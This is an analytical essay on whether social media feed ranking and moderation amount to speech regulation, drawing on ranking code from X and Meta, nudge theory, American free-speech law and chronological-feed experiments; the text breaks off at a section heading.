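# Are platform design decisions a form of speech regulation? The argument that curation cannot be avoided

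## What platforms decide about speech, and what is in dispute

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter), TikTok and Reddit let members of the public publish posts and read one another's. The companies that run them write very little of what appears there, but they decide which posts may stay up, in what order each person sees them, and what that person can do in response. Some of these decisions are written rules. Others are software settings, and many users never learn that anyone chose them.

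Scholars, companies and courts disagree about whether filtering and ordering other people's speech amounts to regulating it. Some argue that it does, whether or not the company intends it, and that no platform can avoid doing it. Opponents reply that a platform could leave speech alone, as a telephone company does, or that a feed built for one user only reflects that user's tastes. American states have passed laws on how platforms moderate and order posts, and whether courts uphold those laws depends partly on whose speech a feed is.

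A feed is the stream of posts that a platform shows a user, and ranking means deciding their order. Content moderation means removing, labelling or demoting posts under a platform's written rules. Curation is broader and covers any selecting and ordering of other people's posts, by people or software.

### How a post reaches a reader

Meta, Facebook's owner, has published an outline of how it assembles the main feed. When someone opens the app, the software gathers an inventory of every new post, and every older post with new activity, from that person's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined. The inventory leaves out posts that Facebook has flagged as breaking its Community Standards, the company's written rules, so those posts get no position in the feed.

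The software then predicts how this person would react to each remaining post. It uses thousands of signals, including how often the person interacts with a given friend's posts, how long they tend to look at photographs, and the battery level of their device. More than 100 prediction models estimate, for example, the chance that the person will comment on the post, share it or hide it. Some use survey responses to estimate whether the person would call the post worth their time. Others assess the post itself, and if the software rates it as probably "problematic", Facebook may leave it up but show it lower down. The software combines all of this into one relevance score and orders the posts by it. It also tries to avoid showing several posts in a row from the same Page. Finally, it adds recommended posts from accounts the person does not follow, and then advertisements.

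X has released some of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces one post through the 2025 version. The post is a reply by someone who pays for X's blue checkmark, scored for a reader who does not follow that person. Each time a reader opens the "For You" feed, the software collects about 1,700 candidate posts. It keeps the reply only if the reply is less than 48 hours old and the reader has not already seen it. It then attaches further information to it, including the author's checkmark. A model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts, and the post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The software multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. If X has switched them on, four filters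 then remove anything that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The remaining posts appear in the feed alongside advertisements and account suggestions.

In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of what Grok counts as spam. The multipliers are only the values written into the code, which X can override in operation, and the release did not include the working weights.

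The weights matter because they are where a company's own preferences enter most plainly. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, separate two parts of the score. The predictions are forecasts of what a reader will do. The weights set how much each forecast reaction is worth, and that is a judgment by the platform. Written out, the score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the number of points that reaction earns. In the version that X released in 2023, a reply earned 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published weights for a newer system, and the reply had dropped to 5. The new list, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports it, gives about 20 points when a reader copies a post's link, 4 for a follow, and leaves the repost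 and the like where they were.

An invented case, with only those last two reactions and the reply in the sum, shows what such a change can do.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with replies at 13.5 | Score with replies at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0.325 | 0.240 |
| Question about a local tax | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.435 | 0.180 |

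The tax question ranks first under the old weight and the dog ranks first under the new one, although the reader's habits and the forecasts are the same in both columns. This weakens the idea that a personalised feed only reflects its user, since the user supplies the probabilities but the company decides how much each one counts. The feed also partly reflects other people. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, describes social media recommenders as actuarial because much of what a person sees depends on the past engagement of users the software classes as similar.

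Ranking matters because readers don't seem to search the whole feed for what they want. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American adults screenshots of ten posts from the "popular" feed on Reddit, a site of topic-based discussion boards. They rotated the same ten posts through the positions for different participants and asked each person to pick one to three they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant picked it by about 40%. Participants seldom named position as a reason for their choice, and their ratings of a post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not change with its position. The size of the effect may well differ when people scroll live feeds on their own phones.

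### Defaults, buttons and length limits

Ranking is only one way a platform shapes what people say and see. In *Platform Federalism*, the law professor Monteiro (2026) lists six powers that platform companies hold: to moderate, to curate, to set defaults, to err, to design, and to govern across borders. Monteiro describes the list as partial.

Moderation is the most visible of these decisions. It includes suspending a sitting president's account, attaching a warning to a post, and cutting off the money an author earns from a post. Defaults, the settings that apply unless a user changes them, attract less notice and may reach more people. In September 2024 Meta gave users a control over how much political content they saw, with the default set to show less. In January 2025 it kept the control but changed the default to show more. Monteiro cites an estimate, by a group that included people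 who had worked on such systems, that on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use the ranking controls. If that is right, Meta's change altered the feeds of nearly everyone who had never expressed a preference.

The power to design covers the actions a platform makes possible. A user can repost on X but cannot repost a comment on Instagram. When Twitter doubled its length limit from 140 characters to 280, researchers found that political discussion there became more civil but less empathetic and respectful. Facebook rebuilt its feed in 2018 to favour comments, reshares and emoji reactions. It later gave the "angry" reaction no weight, after internal research had linked it to posts that broke the rules. The decision about the "angry" reaction is hard to classify as either ranking or moderation.

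Monteiro's remaining two powers are easier to overlook. One is choosing which mistakes to tolerate, since mistakes are certain at the volume these companies handle. Monteiro asks who should get to make them. The other is setting rules for the whole world, because companies prefer a single set. A platform typically blocks a post only in the country whose government demands its removal, but a post that breaks the company's own policy disappears everywhere.

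Notifications are also among these choices, since an alert shows a post to someone who had not opened the app. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's released code for push notifications still relies on a recommendation service that places posts from paying, blue-checkmark accounts first unless X changes that setting.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about platforms tend to run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

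Whether platform design changes who is heard is an empirical question. Experiments like the one on Reddit's feed provide relevant evidence, as do trials in which researchers switch off the ranking.

Courts decide whether the law treats a platform's design as the company's own speech. If ordering posts counts as expressive activity, which American courts protect as speech because it conveys a message, then a state that dictates the order is interfering with speech and must justify doing so. Otherwise, the state has much more freedom to regulate the order.

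Whether anyone should hold this power is a political question. Some would leave it with the companies. Monteiro describes two camps of reformers. One would take the power away by requiring platforms to treat all opinions alike. The other, which has shaped European Union law, would let companies keep it but require them to follow fair procedures and report on their decisions. Monteiro proposes handing most of it to organised communities of users.

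Whether a decision affects speech, whether it is itself speech, and whether it serves the public well are separate questions. If a telephone company doubled the price of calls after midnight, it would change who talked to whom, yet few lawyers would call the price an opinion. A newspaper's choice of articles is plainly protected speech, but a person may accept that and still think a town with a single newspaper is badly served.

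### Why some writers call private rules regulation

In everyday legal usage, regulation means a state making rules and backing them with fines or prison. A platform's rules are private and come with the service. The platform enforces them by removing or demoting content and suspending accounts, and users who dislike the rules can close their accounts.

The wider use of "regulation" owes much to Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he argued that four forces regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning the way a place is built. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers even when no police officer is present. On the internet, the architecture is software code. A text box that accepts only 140 characters limits the length of every message, even if no rule forbids longer ones.

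Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, argued that the usual analogies fit platforms badly, and that platforms are better understood as systems of governance that regulate online speech with little direct accountability to their users. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, described speech regulation in the twentieth century as having two sides, the state and the speaker. The companies that carry speech now form a third side, with power over speakers and under pressure from states. Langvardt (2018), in *Regulating Online Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that Facebook is in many ways "more like a government than a traditional company".

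Langvardt goes further and speaks of private censorship, but uses the term descriptively, to include deletions that almost everyone welcomes, such as the removal of sexual images posted without the subject's consent. "Regulation" is best read descriptively too. A platform regulates speech in Lessig's or Klonick's sense when its choices govern what people can say and hear. This does not imply that the choices are wrong, or that the legal limits on governments apply to them.

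### Public square, private curator, open line

The public square view is based on how people use platforms. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social networking sites, and Justice Kennedy wrote that social media was among the most important places for exchanging views. Langvardt reasons that if platforms have taken over the role of streets and parks, the big questions about free speech are too important to leave to the lawyers of a few young companies. On this view, platforms should admit speakers on equal terms, though American courts have not used the comparison to hold private platforms to that standard.

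Those who see the platform as a private curator compare it with a newspaper. They say an editor may refuse a letter for any reason, and a platform that removes or buries a post is using the same freedom. Technology trade associations took this position against Florida and Texas laws that restricted moderation. According to the legal news site JD Supra, they argued that the laws infringed the platforms' right to organise the content they publish. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the American public prefers private governance of speech, so anyone who proposes new public regulation of social media carries the burden of persuasion. The newspaper comparison is weaker on scale, since a newspaper does not host most of its readers' conversations.

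Others hold that a platform need not manage speech at all. Their usual model is the common carrier, a business such as a telephone company that must serve everyone without discrimination. Monteiro notes that laws based on this model also borrow from the rules that require hotels and restaurants to admit the public. Supporters of these laws often ask for viewpoint neutrality, which means treating posts alike whatever opinion they express. Even some critics of the companies doubt that this would work. Langvardt wants the public to guarantee speech rights against platforms, but still calls moderation indispensable because without it users would be overwhelmed by spam and disturbing images. Whether any rule for ordering posts can be neutral in its effects is a harder question.

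### The American law in outline

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes has no constitutional claim against Facebook. According to a review of Klonick's article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the state may penalise fraud, true threats and the infringement of intellectual property, but not most harassment, hate speech or falsehood. Much of what platforms remove under their own rules is therefore speech that no American legislature could forbid. The amendment also protects companies as speakers, which is why it matters so much to them whether the law treats curation as speech.

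Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, shields online services from liability as the publisher of what others post. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith. According to Monteiro, Congress hoped to give users control, and members debating the measure talked at least as much about filtering software from independent firms as about what the services themselves might do. Those tools never became important, and the companies ended up with the power. Because Section 230 is an ordinary law, Congress can amend it or attach conditions to it. Monteiro would offer the immunity only to platforms that share power with their users.

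The two protections are in slight tension, because a platform can argue in one case that it is not the publisher of a user's post and in another that its arrangement of such posts is its own expression. These positions are compatible, since the first concerns the content of a post and the second its selection. They come closest to conflicting when somebody sues over a recommendation.

Much also depends on how a company challenges a law. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the whole statute. In an as-applied challenge, it argues only that a particular application is unconstitutional, for instance to its own feed. The Supreme Court has made facial challenges hard to win. In free speech cases, the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones, according to FindLaw's summary of *Moody v. NetChoice*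 (2024). If a state law on how online services order content is broad enough to cover a social feed, an email inbox and a list of second-hand cars, a court hearing a facial challenge has to consider all of them. A company can therefore fail to overturn the statute and later win on its own feed, because the first loss does not settle whether the feed is speech.

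## The argument that every feed must be curated

Disputes about whose speech a feed represents depend partly on a broader claim that nobody can run a feed without favouring some speakers over others. If this is true, a company cannot keep a promise to leave its users' speech alone. The argument for the claim has four steps.

1. People post more than any one reader can read.
2. Something must therefore settle which posts a reader meets first, whether it is a rule, a person's judgment or a draw of lots.
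3. Whatever settles the order helps some speakers reach that reader and leaves others unread.
4. So no feed is neutral in its effect on speakers.

The first step depends on how many posts are available, so it does not hold for everyone. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each visit, more than anyone will read in a sitting. But a person who follows six relatives and sees only their posts may read them all. For that reader, the order determines only which posts come first.

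The second step is almost a matter of logic, since a phone shows posts one above another and they must therefore appear in some order. Even a platform that showed nothing until the reader searched would have to order the search results. A telephone company doesn't have to order anything, because each caller chooses the one person to call. Whether a state may make platforms operate like telephone companies is discussed later, with the Texas and Florida laws.

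Most of the disagreement concerns the third step, because "helps" is a comparison. A post in tenth place does worse than it would have done in first, but every post in a feed has some position, so there is no neutral placement to compare it with. Newest-first order, which many people treat as neutral, is no more neutral than later methods, because it favours people who post often and people who post when their readers are awake. The chronological feed is familiar because it came first. Monteiro recounts that feeds once generally showed posts from the accounts a user followed, with the latest at the top. Platforms then began to spread posts through reposts by those accounts, and the main ones now rely heavily on predictions.

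### Five posts and two places

An invented case makes the third step easier to check. A reader has time for two posts, and five are waiting.

| Post | Minutes since posting | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Lower of two approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10% | 1% | 40% |
| B | 180 | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| C | 120 | 5% | 2% | 60% |
| D | 1 | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| E | 360 | 30% | 1% | 50% |

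The last column assumes that readers belong to two political camps. It shows the lower of the two camps' approval rates for each post, so C's 60% means that at least 60% of each camp approves of it. The four simple rules give four different results.

| Ordering rule | Posts the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Newest first | D and A |
| Most likely to get a like | E and A |
| Chance of a like plus five times the chance of a reply | B and E |
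| Highest approval across both camps | C and E |

Under the third rule, B scores 0.08 + 5 × 0.09 = 0.53, E scores 0.35, A and C tie at 0.15, and D scores 0.02. The fourth rule is a simple form of what researchers call bridging. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, describes bridging algorithms as amplifying posts likely to please people who usually disagree.

Every post reaches the reader under at least one rule, but none does under all four. E is left out only when the newest posts come first, because it is six hours old. B draws many replies, and at least one camp mostly dislikes it. It appears only under the rule that counts replies. None of the rules refers to anyone's opinion, but B's author has good reason to care which one the platform picks.

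The example also shows that engineers can change some weights a lot without changing whose posts get read, and then a small further change can make a difference. Suppose the platform keeps the third rule but changes how many likes a reply is worth. At any value between a quarter of a like and 25 likes, the reader still sees B and E, though not always in that order. Above 25, C replaces E. X crossed that line when it cut the weight of a reply from 27 likes to ten. Counting only likes and replies, the older formula would have shown the reader B and C, and the newer one would have shown B and E.

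Choosing posts by lottery would protect the company from accusations of favouritism, but authors could still raise their odds by posting more. If the software draws two of the five posts at random, each has a 40% chance of being shown. If D's author posts the same thing three times, the draw contains seven posts, and the chance that the reader sees at least one copy of D rises to 71%, while the chance for each of the other posts falls to 29%. Drawing authors instead of posts would reward whoever opens the most accounts. The reader also loses, since even without duplicates a lottery is as likely to show D, which the reader will almost certainly not like, as E.

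Unlike the five letters, real authors change what they write in response to ranking rules. According to Monteiro, after Facebook decided in 2018 to favour comments and reshares, its own researchers found publishers and political parties reworking their posts toward outrage and sensationalism. A ranking rule therefore affects what people say as well as who hears it, and comparing the same posts under different rules would miss the first effect.

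### Some order is unavoidable, but this order is not

The unavoidability argument has a weak version and a strong one, and people move between them without noticing. In the weak version, some rule must order the posts, and any rule will favour somebody. In the strong version, the platform must be the one to choose the order, and must order posts roughly as it does now. The example of the five posts supports the weak version but counts against the strong one, because the same software could apply any of the four rules to the same posts.

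In 2023, Meta stopped ranking political posts by how many comments and shares it expected them to get. It instead used a system that learned from surveys asking users whether particular posts were informative, worth their time or meaningful to them. In January 2025, it went back to ranking them by engagement. Monteiro uses this example to show how temporary such reforms are, but it also shows that Meta was not forced to use either method.

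Gillespie (2023), a media scholar at Microsoft Research, warns in *The Fact of Content Moderation* that researchers who help companies fix their moderation systems risk accepting both that moderation exists and that it "must exist in the way that it does". He points out that a Texas judge who wants less moderation and a feminist activist who wants more both assume some apparatus for carrying it out. Silicon Valley's apparatus includes an enormous workforce that did not exist before, and Gillespie thinks that workforce's existence may matter more in the long run than any single rule it enforces.

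Scale is the usual defence of the strong version. In an earlier book, Gillespie wrote that the self-government of small early forums could not survive at the size platforms have reached. Monteiro replies that this confuses the tools with the people who use them. Sorting millions of posts requires automated systems, but a community of users, rather than the company, could tell those systems what to look for. Monteiro's scheme for doing this is a prototype on paper, so how well it would work on a network the size of Facebook is unknown. Still, the objection is sound as far as it goes, because the need for software does not settle who should direct it.

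A company might argue that competition forces it to pursue engagement, because if it stopped, it would lose users to platforms that still did. This is a more serious defence than the appeal to logic, though the record is mixed. When Zuckerberg announced the 2018 change, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company was willing to accept that drop, but it did so because it feared that falling engagement would hurt the business later.

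### Neutral effect and neutral aim

Someone can accept that every order has winners and losers and still ask the platform not to take sides. This second kind of neutrality concerns the platform's aims. Alexander Meiklejohn, an American philosopher of free speech, illustrated it in 1948 with the moderator of a town meeting, in a passage quoted in *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015). A competent moderator stops speakers from wasting time but never refuses to hear a proposal because of the side it takes. Rambling speakers lose more time under this moderator than concise ones do, but most people would still call the moderator fair.

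The unavoidability argument therefore shows only that avoiding deliberate favouritism will not make the results equal. It does not justify a platform that pushes down one party's posts on purpose.

Aims are hard to judge too, because a platform can express a view of what is worth reading through a rule that ignores opinions. Showing the newest posts first and ranking posts by how likely they are to get a like both pass Meiklejohn's test. So, probably, does the bridging rule, which treats the two camps identically, although it disadvantages anyone whose views only one camp can tolerate. Brown imagines a chief executive who adopts bridging because she thinks less polarisation is good for democracy, and considers that decision no less expressive than a written ban on hate speech. Brown reaches a similar conclusion about ranking purely by engagement. The editor of a local paper who tells the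 staff to print only what readers find engaging, because people who work all day deserve a good time, is following an editorial philosophy.

West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, whose paper Brown discusses, disagree, arguing that moderation conveys a platform's values while ranking only predicts, by modelling users statistically and maximising some measure of success. Brown replies that one should ask what the platform is trying to predict, and why. That seems right about values, whatever it means for the law, because data alone cannot determine that a platform should forecast likes. By Monteiro's account, Meta's leaders took comfort in the idea that their 2018 measure did not reflect executives' own judgments of which content was valuable. But they had judged engagement to be a good proxy for value, and the outrage followed from that choice.

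### Why removing nothing does not maximise speech

On the argument so far, a platform that ordered posts without regard to opinion and took nothing down would still affect who gets heard. Grimmelmann, Gillespie and Monteiro also deny that it would let the most speech through, for reasons that have little to do with ordering.

Grimmelmann, a law professor, begins with the *Los Angeles Times* "wikitorial" of June 2005, an editorial on the Iraq War that ran on the same technology as Wikipedia and that any reader could rewrite. Readers first fought over whether it should support or oppose the war. Then somebody replaced the text with a two-word insult to the United States, and the rewriting sped up. By the second day people were posting hardcore pornography, and the paper shut the page down less than 48 hours after opening it. Wikipedia, which also lets almost anyone edit, was by then one of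 the internet's successes. Grimmelmann attributes the difference to moderation, which he defines broadly as the governance that structures participation in a community to encourage cooperation and prevent abuse.

Grimmelmann's account of overuse explains why a lack of rules can reduce speech. When too many people post too much, they can overload the machines, which he calls congestion. They can also overload the participants' attention, so that bad material crowds out good and people can no longer find what they want. He calls this cacophony. Spam is the classic cause of both, because the sender gains a little from each message while everyone else has to sort through them.

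Suppose a company selling diet pills posts 20 advertisements in the last minute, and the feed runs newest first. The reader now sees two advertisements and none of the five posts, even though no one has deleted anything and all five authors remain free to speak.

In *Moderation Is The Commodity* (2018), which the technology blog Techdirt excerpted from his book *Custodians of the Internet*, Gillespie argues that platforms sell moderation. Anyone with a little skill and money could build a site where people post whatever they please, he writes, but in all likelihood it would fill with hate and pornography until people abandoned it. He says companies combine removing, recommending and featuring posts to produce the "right" feed for each user, where "right" may mean ethical and healthy or may mean good for advertising revenue.

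Monteiro makes the political version of the point, arguing that a feed open to all lawful speech buries its users in spam and legal material that almost nobody wants to see, which keeps them from the conversations they came for. One of his examples is r/IamA, a Reddit board where people with unusual jobs or lives answer questions from the public. Its moderators decide who is notable or interesting enough to get a post. In a brief to the Supreme Court, moderators of two of Reddit's law boards said this selectiveness was why r/IamA was larger than its less selective rivals. They were defending the kind of work they do themselves, and other factors may explain the difference in size, but the example at least shows selection and popularity going together.

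Not everyone who supports moderation agrees that it increases speech. *Content Moderation*, an article on a libertarian website, concedes that, other things being equal, excluding some speech leaves less of it overall. It defends moderation anyway, because platforms would otherwise become ungovernable and less hospitable to most users. The disagreement is over what to count. Removal always reduces speech if speech means messages that exist on a server, but removing the diet-pill advertisements increases it if speech means messages that reach a willing listener. Most people value free speech because they want an audience, which favours the second measure, but the first does not require anyone to decide who counts as a willing listener.

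The spam argument has limits. The wikitorial is a single case and an unusually fragile one, since one vandal can wipe out everybody's work on a shared page. A feed that shows only accounts the reader has chosen is much harder to flood, though strangers can still fill the replies. Spam also doesn't justify every kind of rule. *Content Moderation* observes that moderators deal far more often with spam and everyday invective than with heated political argument. A platform can fight much of the spam without looking at opinions, by capping how often an account may post or by charging a small fee, a technique Grimmelmann classes as pricing. Grimmelmann also says that moderation need only keep abuse within acceptable bounds, at an acceptable cost.

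Moderators can also commit abuses. One of Grimmelmann's examples of manipulation is a moderator on a science forum who deletes posts by climate scientists and leaves up posts by people who deny climate change. The same power that lets moderators remove diet pill spam lets them do this. Someone can therefore accept the need for spam rules without accepting any particular company's handling of political speech.

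### The cafeteria and the feed

Philosophers and public policy scholars have long debated a very similar argument. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine Carolyn, who runs food services for a large school system. Students tend to take whichever dishes catch their eye. Carolyn can lay out the food to raise profits, to steer students toward what is good for them, or at random, but she has to lay it out somehow. Thaler and Sunstein call someone in her position a choice architect. They define a nudge as any feature of the setting that predictably changes what people do without forbidding options or significantly changing their economic incentives.

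Thaler and Sunstein conclude from this that no design is neutral and that it makes no sense to oppose nudging as such. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, reject their claim that the anti-nudge position is a "literal non-starter". They argue that a setting may influence people by accident or because somebody rearranged it to influence them, and that only in the second case is anyone trying to change another person's behaviour. Responsibility depends on that difference. If the inevitability of an outcome excused bringing it about, one could argue that killing is permissible because everyone must die someday.

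The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch had made a related objection in 2010. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, quotes them as granting that an untouched setting might distort people's decisions just as strongly, but arguing that deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another". Applied to platforms, the objection would be that newest-first order may well favour night owls and compulsive posters, but nobody is using it to get people to do anything, whereas a company that tunes a feed to hold people's attention is imposing its will on them.

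In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) defend a narrower form of Thaler and Sunstein's claim, arguing that control by somebody who knows what will happen cannot be avoided. They accept that paternalism and nudging in the original sense are avoidable, because Carolyn need not try to improve anyone's welfare. They also regard it as trivially true that every setting influences people somehow, which critics never denied.

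They illustrate this by changing the story. Angry customers get Carolyn sacked, and a skeleton staff who know nothing about the effects of layout happen to put the dishes back almost exactly as she had them. Then James arrives, who knows as much about behaviour as Carolyn did. He sees what the layout will make people choose and happily leaves it alone. Carolyn arranged the food and James did nothing, yet the customers seem to have the same complaint against both, or the same lack of one. Naïve Bill, by contrast, understands the effect of just one arrangement and decides to try it. He could have refrained, so the complaint against him stands. For people like Carolyn and James, a layout is no better just because nobody designed it. The same is true of a random layout if the manager can predict its results.

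The large platforms resemble Carolyn much more than Bill. Meta has prediction models and internal research, so it presumably has a fair idea of which kinds of author would gain if it moved everyone to a newest-first feed. The owner of a small hobby forum who has never looked at the figures can more honestly claim to have left things alone. However, Ivanković and Moles's argument covers only cases where the options are few and the effects fairly stable. Predicting whether a reader will like a post fits that description much better than predicting what a million readers will come to believe. A platform's responsibility for who gets seen is therefore easier to establish than its responsibility for the state of public opinion.

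The comparison fails in one important respect. A feed arranges what other people have to say rather than food, so an arrangement that suits every reader may still be unfair to an author. Most of the nudge literature concerns what a choice architect owes the person choosing. A platform also has to answer to the people whose posts it displays, and they may want different things from its readers.

Sunstein later wrote, in an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, that it is pointless to object to choice architecture in general but reasonable to object to particular nudges, including those by governments. Ivanković and Moles reach a similar position, which is the weak version of the claim about feeds. Their argument answers the objection that somebody arranged the setting on purpose, but not any objection to what the arrangement promotes.

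### When influence becomes regulation

According to the same abstract, nature and the weather both nudge people. Rain keeps people away from a demonstration, but it would be odd to say that rain regulates the right to assemble. So showing that every feed influences speech is not enough to show that every feed regulates it.

One way to mark the difference is by intention. Yeung (2016), in *The Forms and Limits of Choice Architecture as a Tool of Government*, counts nudging as a regulatory technique because the architect "intentionally seeks to influence another's behavior" by designing the setting. By this test, a platform that ranks posts to keep people scrolling is regulating its readers. Whether it is also regulating authors is less clear, because the company does not usually want the author of a dull but important post to go unheard, though it knows and accepts that some will.

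Removal and demotion are simpler, because the platform aims them at particular posts. Brown argues that hiding a post so well that hardly anyone can find it is so similar to deleting it that if either needs a justification, both do. People mostly speak to reach others, and both measures prevent that. Suppose a company cut B's score under the reply rule to a fifth, from 0.53 to about 0.11, because its written policy called the topic "problematic". B would disappear from the reader's two posts, just as it does under newest first, but in this case somebody has made a judgment about B and acted on it.

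Brown finds it harder to say that a platform wrongs people when it only predicts that their posts will be boring. The platform has not interfered with them, and free speech rights usually protect people from interference but do not guarantee them an audience. Readers are also entitled to ignore people. But attention on these networks is very concentrated. Brown cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of the views. If democracy requires that citizens have a real chance to influence politics, this concentration may be a problem even when no platform has demoted anyone. Brown suggests public remedies, such as antitrust action or grants for a variety of forums with different algorithms, that would leave each platform free to choose its own ranking system.

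The word "regulation" fits some design decisions better than others. It fits deleting or demoting a post under a written rule, and it fits ranking by engagement reasonably well, at least for readers. It hardly fits a sort by time that a programmer wrote without much thought. But if the company later studies that sort, learns whom it favours and keeps it anyway, the case becomes more like James's cafeteria. Lessig's looser usage, in which even a speed bump regulates, would include most of these decisions.

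Other critics care less about the intention behind nudges than about whether people can control them. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt describes their worry that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to bring under individual or democratic control, which leaves people subject to what he calls "alien control". This suggests that a platform's ranking rule would be troubling to the extent that users have no say in it, and much less so if they could change or escape it.

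### Freedom to leave and freedom to follow

Those who dislike the word "regulation" argue that users can leave, since nobody has to use Facebook. *Content Moderation* remarks that a rival website is far easier to set up than a new lecture hall or satellite television network. If people can leave at any time, the platform's rules look more like the rules of a private club than like law. Some economists and lawyers go further and argue that users' ability to leave disciplines the platforms. Monteiro cites Adams and Bambauer, who claim that the big platforms compete for users through the quality of their curation, and that this benefits both sides. He contrasts their view with that of the media scholar C. Edwin Baker, who argued that what audiences consume is poor evidence of what they prefer.

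A rule is still a rule when people are free to leave, though that freedom affects how harsh the rule is and whether people can fairly be said to have accepted it. A golf club regulates what its members wear even though they may resign, and a state's traffic laws are still laws for people who could move across the border. In a debate about choice architecture, Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, published a sharper example. Suppose a country presumed that every citizen supported the incumbent leader in an election unless they indicated otherwise. Voters could opt out freely, but the arrangement would still be open to serious question.

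Leaving a platform also doesn't let users escape curation, because the next platform will have too many posts as well and will have to put them in some order. Users who leave get a different rule, perhaps a better one. In *Anarchy, Status Updates, and Utopia*, Grimmelmann argues that online spaces free of technical power are not possible, because whoever controls the software makes the rules, and that there is also social power behind this technical power. Leaving is hard for speakers largely for social reasons. A reader can quickly find other things to read, but someone with 40,000 followers cannot make them move to a new platform.

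The choice of whom to follow is a better objection, because it concerns what readers do while they stay on the platform. If I see only what my chosen accounts post, it seems that I have done the curating and the platform has just delivered the results. The claim that a personalised feed is also the reader's own work is separate, and belongs with the discussion of California's limits on feeds for minors. The case is stronger for following because it is a deliberate act.

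Readers' choice of whom to follow does not settle the matter in every feed. The five-post example did not depend on where the posts came from. If the reader follows all five authors, there are still only two places, and the four rules still pick four different pairs. Following narrows the pool, but the ordering rule still decides who gets read unless the pool is small enough for the reader to finish. Platforms also influence the pool when they suggest accounts or add posts from strangers.

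It is hard to infer from the small number of users who change their ranking controls that the rest approve of the default, even though a company can answer that anyone who dislikes it may switch it off. Ivanković and Moles reply to a similar argument about cafeterias. In their example, a student named Jeff reads posters warning him how the layout affects his choices. He heeds them for a while, but stops noticing them once he is busy with final exams and a social life. People can resist any one influence if they think about it, but reflection takes effort, and they don't have enough energy to think about every influence.

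"Regulation" is least accurate for a feed that contains only accounts the reader picked without prompting, shows the newest posts first, and is regularly read to the end. The reader has done nearly all the selecting there, and the company has done little more than sort the posts by time. Most people's feeds are nothing like that, but researchers have measured how much would change if they were, by switching off the ranking for real users of Facebook, Instagram and X.

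## Facebook, Instagram and X with the ranking switched off

People who want a feed that nobody manages usually ask for a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they chose in order of time and seems to leave the company nothing to decide. In 2023 X offered such a feed under a tab called "Following", beside the ranked "For You" feed that opened by default. Several research teams have assigned real users to a ranked or chronological feed, or compared the two side by side, to learn how ranking changes what people see and whether it affects what they do and think.

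### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess and colleagues, a group of academics and Meta employees, ran the largest of these experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram newest-first feeds and left a comparison group on the ordinary ranked feeds. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The results appeared in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

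People whose feeds were switched from ranked to newest-first order spent far less time on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2023) reported that they went to TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead. Their feeds also held more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by about 69%, but only from roughly three in every hundred posts to about five.

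The new feeds hardly changed participants' attitudes. Any effect on affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party's supporters, was probably smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That is tiny, but participants had spent only about six weeks on their new feeds, on average, when they answered. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year. The experiment therefore could not rule out that six weeks of ranking adds about as much hostility as an average year did over that period.

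In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) kept the ranking but showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures. David Lazer, a political scientist who worked on all four papers from the project, told Fortune that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do".

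Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, drew a stronger conclusion. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, he said the study showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs".

### The ranking changed during the experiment

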